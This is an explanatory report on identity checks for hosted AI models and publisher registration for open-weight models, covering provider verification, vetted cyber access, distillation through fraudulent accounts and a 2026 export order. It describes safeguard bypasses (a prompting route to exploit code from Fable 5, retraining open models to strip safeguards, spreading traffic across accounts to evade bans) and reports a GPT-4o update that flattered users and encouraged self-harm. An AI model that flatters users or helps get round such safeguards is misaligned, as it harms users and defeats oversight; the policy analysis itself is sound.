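# Identity checks for using hosted AI models and for publishing open-weight models

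## Who can be asked for identification when a model is released

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can ask customers to identify themselves before it answers their requests. This is usually called customer verification, or know-your-customer (KYC), a term from banking, where such checks help to catch money laundering. A government can also require identification from anyone who publishes a model for others to download, which is called publisher registration. The two checks identify different people at different times, and the identification is much more useful in one case than in the other.

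A language model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output through a very long calculation. The model's weights are the numbers it uses in that calculation, and training sets their values. The weights and the architecture, which is the plan for how those numbers are combined, are enough to run the model.

A hosted model runs on the provider's machines, and its weights are kept private. Customers reach it through an app or an API, the interface through which their software sends requests and receives answers. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone may download, run and modify it. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares a model to a helper, saying that some companies control your dealings with the helper and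 others let you take the helper home. Some releases fall between the two, such as when a developer gives the weights to vetted researchers before the public.

The question became pressing in 2026 because open-weight and closed models drew closer in ability while US policy treated them differently. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in cyber capabilities by only four to seven months. In June, an export order forced Anthropic to withdraw two hosted models for nearly three weeks, whereas the US government's voluntary review of new frontier models reportedly leaves out open-weight models from American companies (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*).

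### One request to a hosted model

Suppose a small firm builds a homework app on one of OpenAI's models. The firm is OpenAI's customer, and the pupil who types a question is the firm's user. The firm opens an account as an organisation and receives a secret key, which its software attaches to every request. In 2025 OpenAI added an ID-based check for organisations. Litan, an analyst cited in IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025), pointed out that the check verifies the organisation, not its individual users.

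When a pupil asks something, the app forwards the text with the key. The firm can also include a "safety identifier", a string of up to 128 characters that stays the same for that pupil. OpenAI recommends the identifier but does not require it. It advises firms to hash an email address or an internal ID, which scrambles it into a code that does not show the original.

A classifier, a program that sorts requests by risk, then examines the text. OpenAI's developer page *Safety checks* describes what can follow. OpenAI may hold back the answer while it runs further checks, and if the request fails them, the pupil receives nothing. If OpenAI is highly confident of a violation, it blocks that identifier from its models. An organisation that repeatedly crosses a high threshold gets an error and a warning email. If it continues past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off its access to the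 model. These rules chiefly concern biology and chemistry. For suspicious cybersecurity work, OpenAI may suspend only that user if the organisation supplies identifiers, or the whole organisation if it does not.

According to OpenAI's *Your data*, its logs for detecting abuse may contain prompts, answers and the classifier's results, and are kept for up to 30 days by default. Approved customers can have their content left out of the logs, but OpenAI still keeps any image that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material. It can also withdraw the exemption for particular models and customers where it sees a severe risk.

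The provider of a hosted model can withhold an answer or refuse a user or customer at any time. It can also change the model for everyone at once. In April 2025, outside evaluators found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

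A blocked pupil can get around a ban by signing up again under a new email address. OpenAI tells firms to put controls in place against this, because its own block applies to a code and not to a person. The practical case for customer verification is that it makes bans harder to evade by tying them to a person's identity.

### One download

To publish its weights on Hugging Face, one of the most widely used hosting platforms (sites where others publish weights for download), a laboratory opens an account, creates a repository (a folder with a public address), and uploads the files. The files can be very large. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) lists Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, at 1.56 terabytes.

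By default the repository has no gate, so anyone can download the files without logging in. Hugging Face counts each download and collects nothing further from the user for that purpose. Under Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*, a publisher on a paid plan can see daily totals for each model. Hugging Face's biggest customers can buy a log with one line per request, which shows the time, the country, the region or city, and an irreversible hash of the user's ID or, if the user has not logged in, of the internet address. The publisher can tell from the log when and roughly where a file was downloaded, but not who has it.

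A publisher who wants to know more about a model's users can gate access to it. Hugging Face's *Gated models* explains that users must then log in and share their username and email address, and that the publisher may add questions about details such as their employer or country. Approval is automatic unless the publisher chooses to review requests by hand. The publisher may at any time, without notice, block anyone who has been granted access.

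That block prevents further downloads, but the user keeps the files they already have. Running the downloaded model sends nothing to the publisher, so the publisher has no request to inspect and no account to suspend. Casper and colleagues note that anyone who has the weights can trivially switch off the filters that came with them, and that people have retrained thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o, but it can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which had over 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

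Microsoft has tried to withdraw a release at least twice. In 2024 its researchers released a language model, WizardLM 2, and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required toxicity test. By then, several people had downloaded it and uploaded it elsewhere, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. According to the project page, Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), the company removed the code for a text-to-speech system in September 2025, eleven days after announcing its release, after finding people using it in unintended ways. AEmotion Studio's copy, also called *VibeVoice*, still offers the weights, with the missing code restored from a community version. The copying was lawful because Microsoft had released the system under the permissive MIT licence.

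Some publishers give up the ability to remove a model from the start. The French company Mistral released Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a system in which users pass pieces of a file to one another. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, uses this release to show why a developer cannot withdraw access.

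### The parties

A law could demand identification from any of several parties, or make one of them collect it from another.

Customers of a hosted model are the easiest to ask for identification, because they already have a contract with the provider and usually pay it. Open-weight models can have such customers too. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, points out that any company with servers can run published weights and sell access to them. Seven providers were offering Kimi K3 through the OpenRouter marketplace on the day Willison wrote about its release, and each can decide whether to verify its customers. Moonshot AI, the model's developer, deals directly only with the larger providers, because the licence in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* lets anyone copy, change and republish the weights, and requires a separate agreement only from businesses that sell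 access to models and have revenue above $20 million over twelve months.

A model often has more than one publisher. Enthusiasts and small companies take a laboratory's weights, compress them to fit on an ordinary computer, and upload the result under their own accounts. *EvoCache* (2026) examined the 1,000 most-downloaded repositories in GGUF, a file format popular for this purpose, on one day in August 2026. Of the 100 most-downloaded language models in that set, 61 were available from at least two independent publishers. When two publishers had compressed the same model to the same specification, their versions shared no identical file in 98.1% of cases. A duty on "anyone who publishes weights" would therefore fall on many people besides the original developer, and an authority could not match a copy to its source just by comparing files.

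Hosting platforms deal with both uploaders and downloaders, which makes them the natural place to collect names, but they control only their own sites. 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* that when Civitai, a site for image models, banned models that imitate real people, its users moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

Downloaders could identify themselves too. Hugging Face's gate already collects an email address, though that proves little about who someone is. The larger problem is that any one downloader, however well verified, can upload the file again for everyone else.

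That leaves the cloud firm, which rents out the computers. Few people own a machine that can run a model of more than a terabyte, and NTIA observes that large or heavily used models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres. A small model running on a laptop involves no cloud firm. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that cloud firms check their customers' identity, record the purpose of each AI project, and keep the power to revoke access. Most such proposals focus on training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) explains that everyday use is harder to police because the customers who train large models are few and easy to identify, while those who only run them send huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated by software.

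### The ladder of duties

What a law demands of a publisher can be slight or severe. Five duties recur in the debate.

| Duty | What the publisher must do | What the authority gains | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the publisher | Put a real name and contact on the release | Somebody to look for if trouble follows | No |
| Notification | Tell the authority about the release | A record of what came out, when and from whom | No, though early notice leaves time to use other powers |
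| Registration | Give the authority its identity before, or on, releasing weights | A list of publishers and a way to reach them | Only if the authority may refuse or delay an entry |
| Licence to publish | Obtain permission first | A decision over the release | Yes |
| Mandatory testing | Test the model, or let others test it | Evidence of what the model can do | Only if the law makes a pass a condition of release |

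A licence to publish is permission that the state gives a publisher, unlike the Kimi K3 licence and similar documents, in which a publisher gives permission to users.

Registration is the duty whose details matter most. If anyone who files a complete form may publish the same day, the authority keeps a list but cannot block publication. If publishing without a registration number is an offence, and the authority can take months to issue the number, registration is in effect a licence. This difference matters legally in the United States, where courts are wary of prior restraint, meaning government bans on material before it is published. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights count as speech, and argues that any licensing regime should include free-speech protections regardless.

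Testing differs from the other requirements because it concerns the model rather than the publisher. A law could accept test results from an anonymous publisher, or require a name without asking for any information about the model. Arguments for "registration" often rest on the dangers of a particular model, but knowing who published a model does not show how dangerous it is.

None of the five duties restores control over a file that people have already downloaded. After a release, registration gives an authority someone to question, warn about a flaw or fine. Customer verification supports a continuing relationship, in which the provider can refuse the next request. Any duty meant to prevent harm from open weights has to take effect before the upload, so the dispute keeps returning to licences and tests even when a proposal only requires registration.

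### Anonymous, pseudonymous and confidential

People who object to registration often want to protect anonymity, a word that covers several arrangements. A publisher is anonymous if nobody can connect the release to a person or to the publisher's other releases. A pseudonymous publisher uses a stable name other than its legal one, so others can follow its record and decide whether to trust it. Under confidential registration, the authority knows the publisher's legal name but keeps it from the public.

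The hashed safety identifier is a pseudonym in this sense. OpenAI can follow and block one user for months without a name, while the homework firm, which made the code, can work out whose it is. A Hugging Face username works similarly, as does a cryptographic signature, which a publisher adds to a file so that others can check that nobody has altered it. Microsoft and NVIDIA urge companies to use signatures to confirm the origin of open-weight files before testing how a model behaves, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). A signature ties a file to a key, and it identifies a person only if somebody has recorded who holds that key, so a publisher could sign its files and remain pseudonymous.

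Companies also release hosted models anonymously, so customers send their data to a model without knowing whose it is. On August 20, 2026, a free model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter with no developer named. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) counts 20 such "stealth" releases from nine companies in 2025 and 2026. A registration requirement that covered only published weights would not apply to these releases.

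Confidential registration is a compromise that lets an authority trace a publisher without making the publisher's identity public. It protects publishers from hostile strangers and employers, but it does not help those who fear the authority itself. For other publishers, its value depends on who may open the register, on what grounds, and how well the authority secures it.

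## How providers verify the customers of hosted models

Providers of hosted models already run something like confidential registration, in which they learn the legal names of some customers and keep them private. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ask for identification mainly when a customer wants a more capable or less restricted model, or when an account looks suspicious.

### OpenAI's organisation check

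In April 2025, OpenAI began verifying organisations that wanted access to its advanced models. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), verification required a government-issued ID from a country where OpenAI offers its API, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. One person could therefore verify about four organisations a year, which slows down anyone collecting accounts but hardly affects a normal business.

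OpenAI has since tightened the rule. As of November 2026, *API Organization Verification* allows a person to verify only one account or organisation, and OpenAI may block someone who attempts more. The person photographs a physical ID, such as a passport or driving licence, and adds a selfie if OpenAI asks for one. Some products require a business check instead of the ID check or in addition to it. The organisation then supplies its legal name, address and official documents, and sometimes a tax or registration number. OpenAI may compare these details with government records.

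Passing verification makes an organisation eligible for a model, though some models need further approval. An organisation that fails keeps the access it already had. OpenAI's staff can't override the decision or give details about it, and the company does not always allow another attempt. On OpenAI's developer forum, the user ryanlldridge reported sending a screen capture instead of a photo of the physical card. OpenAI rejected it, and the user then found that verification was no longer available to the organisation. One complaint isn't enough to tell how often this happens, but a small mistake can evidently shut out an honest customer.

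OpenAI also occasionally asks individual users for a government ID to confirm that they are eligible to use its services, and makes no exceptions, according to its article *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*

### OpenAI's vetted access for security work

People who defend computer systems often need the same help as people who attack them. To test a repair, a defender may want a program that exploits the original flaw, but a model that refuses to write one for attackers will also refuse the defender. OpenAI's Daybreak programme, first called Trusted Access for Cyber, reduces these refusals for customers OpenAI has vetted.

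OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares three levels of access using one published security flaw. The standard GPT-5.5 refused to write a working exploit and offered defensive tools instead. For a vetted user, the same model wrote the exploit but refused to try it on a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group under stronger checks, also agreed to try it on a live server. OpenAI still intended its safeguards to block vetted users from activities such as stealing credentials or deploying malware.

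In August 2026 OpenAI divided the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defenders and Daybreak Red for advanced work such as developing exploits. The division follows from the two ways a request can be refused. Classifiers screen requests, and OpenAI can switch them off for a vetted customer. The model's training also leads it to decline some requests, whoever makes them. Blue removed the screening from GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model. For Red, OpenAI trained a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to decline less often.

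OpenAI measured the effect with its own set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws together. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. The test covers the work for which OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber, so it gives little evidence of how much Blue helps with everyday defence. The results do show that OpenAI keeps nearly all of the riskiest help for Red, which individuals can't apply for.

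An individual who wants Blue must have a paid plan and protect the account with a physical security key before starting the identity check. OpenAI rejects applicants under 18 and does not offer the programme in every region. Someone who later removes the key can lose access, and must then verify again and reapply. After correcting a fault in its verification process, OpenAI also removed access from the affected individual accounts and told their owners to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

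Organisations go through a different process, in which they may have to describe their security expertise and the work they want to do before OpenAI decides whether to approve them. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval. Red's most specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, needs an additional approval, and API requests for it must come from internet addresses on an agreed list. By late November 2026, reduced refusals on OpenAI's newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, also required Red. An independent researcher with a valid passport therefore gets less from Daybreak on the newest models than an approved company does.

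### Anthropic's ID checks and the Mythos models

Anthropic began asking some Claude users for identification in April 2026. It may ask when a customer tries to use certain capabilities, or during what its *Identity verification on Claude* calls routine platform integrity checks. It may also ask when it sees signs of abuse. According to its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), these include unauthorised resale of Claude and accounts operating from countries Anthropic does not support, such as China, Russia and Iran.

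The customer photographs a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone verifying an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Persona, an outside identity-verification company, collects and holds the ID and selfie. Anthropic decides how Persona may use the data and how long it may keep them, and can open the records when needed, for example to review an appeal. Anthropic does not keep its own copies of the images or use them to train models. It will disclose the data to outsiders only in response to a valid legal demand.

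A customer who fails Anthropic's check can try again several times and then ask its staff to review the case, an option OpenAI does not promise. But failing can have harsher consequences at Anthropic, which bans accounts that do not pass a check prompted by signs of abuse.

Anthropic selects customers for its Mythos models more strictly. It revealed Mythos in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, partly because it was so good at getting past cybersecurity defences, Fortune (2026) reported. In June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards that made the company more confident about general use. After that month's export order closed access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Mythos 5 returned first to a defined set of trusted partners, according to Senator Gillibrand's office's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.2 in November,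 it invited organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply. Everyone else can use Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with strong safeguards in those two fields.

The table compares the checks whose terms the companies have set out in most detail.

| Check | What triggers it | What the company asks for | What passing brings | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI organisation verification | A request for certain models, features or programmes | Physical ID and sometimes a selfie, business records, or both | Eligibility, sometimes subject to further approval | Existing access continues, and staff cannot override the result |
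| Daybreak Blue for individuals | An application | Identity check, paid plan and physical security key | Fewer refusals on some models for defensive work | Standard safeguards stay in place |
| Daybreak Red for organisations | An application | Details of the organisation and its security work | Specialised cyber models and fewer refusals on the newest general ones | Standard safeguards stay in place |
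| Anthropic identity verification | Use of certain capabilities, routine checks or signs of abuse | Physical ID and sometimes a selfie, plus business details for organisations | Continued access, or use of the capability | Further attempts and a review by staff, or a ban if signs of abuse prompted the check |

### Four uses for a verified name

Identifying customers can help a provider exclude people, deter misuse, trace it afterwards, and refuse vetted customers less often. A check that does one of these well may do little for the others.

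To exclude a group of people, a provider has to know the relevant fact about every customer, so verifying only some of them is not enough. When the June export order barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and had to disable the models for all users, according to Senator Gillibrand's office. Bans are also weaker when the provider doesn't know who its users are, because a banned user can sign up again. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, for violations of all kinds (Anthropic, 2026). Users filed about 52,000 appeals and won about 1,700, or roughly 3%. So few appeals may mean that most of the bans were right, or that many people found it easier to open a new account than to appeal.

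A verified name is most useful for tracing a customer who used their own identity and misbehaved later, because it gives investigators somebody to question. In the best-documented cases, Anthropic found the people responsible by other means. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the company matched internet addresses and details attached to requests, and in one case traced accounts to specific researchers at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. Those accounts were fraudulent, so any names on them would probably have misled the investigators.

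A customer who has shown a passport and, as Daybreak requires, made legal declarations about the work is easier to deter than someone with a throwaway account, because they have more to lose by breaking the rules. The size of this effect is unknown because nobody can count the misuse it prevents. Determined users may also switch to another model. According to Anthropic, staff at Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, gave up trying to extract cyber skills from Fable and switched to an older Claude model and one from another American laboratory, because they judged the safeguards there weaker. Those safeguards were not identity checks, but a provider with strict verification could lose the same kind of user to one without it.

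The only direct benefit honest customers get from being identified is fewer refusals. This gives them a reason to cooperate, while people the provider wants to exclude have reason not to. OpenAI argues that wider access requires more confidence about who is using a model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have permission to target them. An ID establishes only who the user is, so OpenAI relies on monitoring and limits on approved uses for the rest.

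### Distillation through fraudulent accounts

The largest published cases of evasion involve distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic objects when a competitor distils Claude without permission, and it does not sell access to Claude in China.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. In a June 10 letter to two senators, it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of generating more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI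 model capabilities*, reported that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

The accounts in the Alibaba case averaged about 1,150 exchanges each, or about 26 a day over the 45-day campaign. A programmer could easily reach that in ordinary work. Similar calculations are possible for other campaigns in Anthropic's February and September reports.

| Campaign | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges | Average per account | Average per account per day |
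|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported in February | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | About 670 | Dates not published |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | About 270 | About 13 |
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5 | Almost 25,000 | Over 28.8 million | About 1,150 | About 26 |
| Moonshot, ten days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 56 | About 6 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | About 860 | About 860 |

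Some accounts in each campaign must have been much busier than the average, and accounts that Anthropic banned early had less time to send requests. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CNBC that accounts sending thousands of requests instead of a few dozen were one warning sign, according to Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*. The traffic per account on Alibaba's busiest day would have stood out in this way, but the average account in the Moonshot case sent fewer requests than many legitimate accounts.

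This makes it hard to design an identity check based on how much a single account is used. If Anthropic had asked for an ID from every account that reached 1,000 exchanges, Alibaba's operators could have avoided the check by spreading their 28.8 million exchanges over about 28,800 accounts, roughly 15% more than they had. A threshold of 500 would have required about 57,600 accounts. Klein says that some organisations create tens or hundreds of thousands of fraudulent accounts, so either number is achievable.

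Checking everyone at sign-up would close that gap. With a limit of one account per ID, the operators would have needed nearly 25,000 identities that passed, but every honest customer would also have had to go through the check. After the February case, Anthropic took the narrower step of strengthening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes that fraudulent accounts had used most.

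The patterns that revealed the campaigns were visible only across accounts. Anthropic's example is a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which seems harmless until tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic now tries to attribute suspicious traffic to an organisation instead of banning accounts one at a time. When it banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to another group.

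All of these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and was asking Washington for help when it wrote its June letter. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not answer CNBC's requests for comment. Anthropic says it attributes the campaigns with high confidence, and OpenAI and Google have reported similar attempts on their own models. Outsiders can't check the account counts, though, and the counts leave out any accounts Anthropic didn't detect.

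### Resale of access

Even an accurate check identifies only the customer, who may be passing along requests from people the provider cannot see. This is often legitimate, as when the homework firm sends on its pupils' questions. But some resellers sell access to people the provider has excluded. Anthropic found one such network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers.

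Anthropic says that some resellers also store their users' exchanges with Claude and sell them to laboratories, and that the Chinese company SenseTime bought such transcripts. A laboratory can train on them without a Claude account, so checks on Anthropic's customers would not cover it. Anthropic also says that MiniMax set up its own resale service through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax.

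Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as coming from their own models. The forwarded material included live credentials for a Russian government database. Anthropic would have needed Moonshot's and DeepSeek's cooperation to identify the people who wrote the requests.

OpenAI tries to close this route in Daybreak by contract. Approved organisations may use the reduced refusals only for their own security work, and may not resell the access or build it into a product for customers. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* says that security firms serving outside clients can join as partners, but they operate the models themselves and do not give clients access. These terms are easier to enforce among a limited number of vetted organisations than among millions of ordinary accounts,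 because OpenAI knows whom to hold responsible.

For ordinary accounts, Anthropic has had more success by limiting what they can extract. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* cited early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. The methods focus on the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers, which is the most valuable material for training a rival model. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic now restricts moving that reasoning between accounts and uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract it. Persistent abusers face bans, usage caps and charges for blocked requests.

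These defences inspect behaviour, so most of them work without a customer's name. They also cost money. Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that the company's classifier wrongly flags less than 0.1% of legitimate use and that the company banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation. The reduction in the article's title applies to reasoning text, not to Claude's ordinary answers, which a reseller can still save and sell.

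## How far governments can make providers verify their customers

OpenAI and Anthropic designed their own identity checks and can change them whenever they like. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed a nationality test through the export order that led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models. The dispute ended after nineteen days, before any court had decided whether the department could impose such a test.

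### The June 2026 export order

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had the stronger safeguards and was open to anyone, while Mythos 5 went only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers prompted the model to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code that showed how to exploit the flaw.

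On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick barred the company from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced the same day that the company was disabling both models for all customers to make sure it complied.

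The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described it as making a cyber weapon operable and said Anthropic had refused to fix or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the bypass narrow and the flaws minor. When it later tested other models, all of them could produce the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the order did not cover, and Anthropic's own Claude Haiku 4.5.

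Anthropic had been asking some customers for identification since April, but those checks could not establish whether a customer was foreign under export rules, which was the question Lutnick had raised. The rules treat a person as foreign if they are neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. A Canadian passport holder may be a US permanent resident, and an ordinary American driving licence does not show citizenship. Anthropic would have needed new evidence even from users it had already verified, and the order took effect immediately.

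Business customers made the task even harder. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warns that companies may have to control every internal tool and automated agent that sends prompts to a restricted model, as well as the people who log in directly. For example, a company that ran a homework app on Fable 5 would have had to determine each pupil's nationality.

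Around June 18, false reports circulated that Fable 5 had returned with mandatory identity checks and blocking by nationality. Tech Jacks Solutions, one of the sites that had carried the story, withdrew it four days later in *Reports of Identity Checks and Nationality Controls on Fable 5 Are Unconfirmed* (2026). Both models were still off then.

The first real easing came on June 26 and covered only Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government therefore no longer restricted access by nationality for people who worked at organisations it trusted. It kept the controls on Fable 5 because it could not list that model's users.

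Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. In return, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, to work with the government on standards and releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic's own statement gives more detail:

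- Government testers will get early access to models that advance national-security capabilities, and to their safeguards, before a broad release.
- Anthropic will tell the government quickly about significant bypasses and misuse, and share its threat reports before it publishes them.
- It will dedicate staff and computing power to joint security research.
- It will work with the government and other companies on a voluntary standard for the industry.

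Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also interrupts more harmless coding work. None of these terms requires Anthropic to identify its users. The settlement replaced the order's nationality test with limits on what the model would do for any user.

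The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reports that Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. In July Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit models whose developers do not follow the government's voluntary review process (S&P Global, 2026).

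### Whether answering a prompt is an export

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations, which control civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. It normally publishes rules that apply to everyone, but it can also tell a single company, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter, that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. Kessler said BIS does not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments to impose it, as it would to decide a licence application.

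Lutnick relied on two powers. One allows BIS to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an export will reach military-intelligence users in listed countries, such as China and Russia. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gives the fear about foreign intelligence services a factual basis, but finds no precedent for using that fear to justify controls on every foreign person in every country. On June 18, two House members from each party wrote to Lutnick to ask whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice steps that the Act requires for the second power (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export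 Administration Regulations*, 2026).

Both powers depend on there being an export, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* asks whether a reply to a prompt is one. If a Canadian engineer sends Fable 5 a prompt from Toronto, the government has to show that something controlled left the United States. If she sends the same prompt from Boston, where she is working on a visa, nothing crosses a border, and the government has to rely on the deemed export rule. That rule treats a company that releases technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as having exported it to that person's home country. Under BIS regulations, a release happens when a foreign person inspects something in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either in an oral or written exchange.

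In both cities the engineer sees only the answer, while the weights stay on the server. Rozenshtein points out that the weights are the clearest example of controllable technology. A control on weights alone would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including researchers who could fix the safeguards, but not ordinary users. To cover ordinary users, Commerce has to treat either access to the running model or its answers as the export.

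In an opinion for a company that offered computing over the internet, BIS (2009) treated supplying computing capacity as a service outside the regulations, because the provider sends the customer no software or technology. It concluded that the provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. The provider still needed a licence if it knew that its service would directly help someone build missiles in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extends the reasoning to people who use software on a remote server without downloading it. Mayer Brown adds that industry has relied widely on these opinions and that they remain on the BIS website.

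Commerce has some room to argue that Fable 5 is different. The 2009 opinion concerned customers who ran their own programs, which the provider could not see. Fable 5 writes the answer itself, so using it is closer to hiring a consultant than to renting a computer. The 2014 opinion also acknowledged that "there may be export of technology" when people use software remotely.

The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using a controlled item. Rozenshtein suggests that some of Fable 5's answers could qualify, for example if they helped someone build equipment for cyberattacks. The engineer has plainly received any answer she reads, so there is no dispute about whether it was released to her. But most answers have nothing to do with weapons, and Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole without naming any controlled item that they help to make.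 Rozenshtein concludes that a blanket ban would have to rest on a factual claim that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers. The settlement fits this theory better than any other, since Commerce lifted the ban after Anthropic improved the filter.

Commerce could also argue that access to a model might amount to a release of the technology inside it if a rival can train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. Harvard Law Review expects Commerce to make this argument. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group would distill Mythos. The report has a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the issue.

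A comparison with ordinary software weakens the distillation argument. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which a computer can run but people can hardly read. The deemed-export rule covers source code but expressly excludes object code, although a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code. Harvard Law Review reasons that if the chance of reconstruction does not make sharing object code a release, the chance of distillation should not make sharing a model's answers one. This works well for the engineer in Boston but less well for Toronto, because sending object code abroad is still an export. For Toronto, the better objection is that no copy of Fable 5 leaves the server in any form. Distillation also takes bulk use, about 28.8 million exchanges in the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, so it is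 a poor reason to stop one foreigner from sending one prompt.

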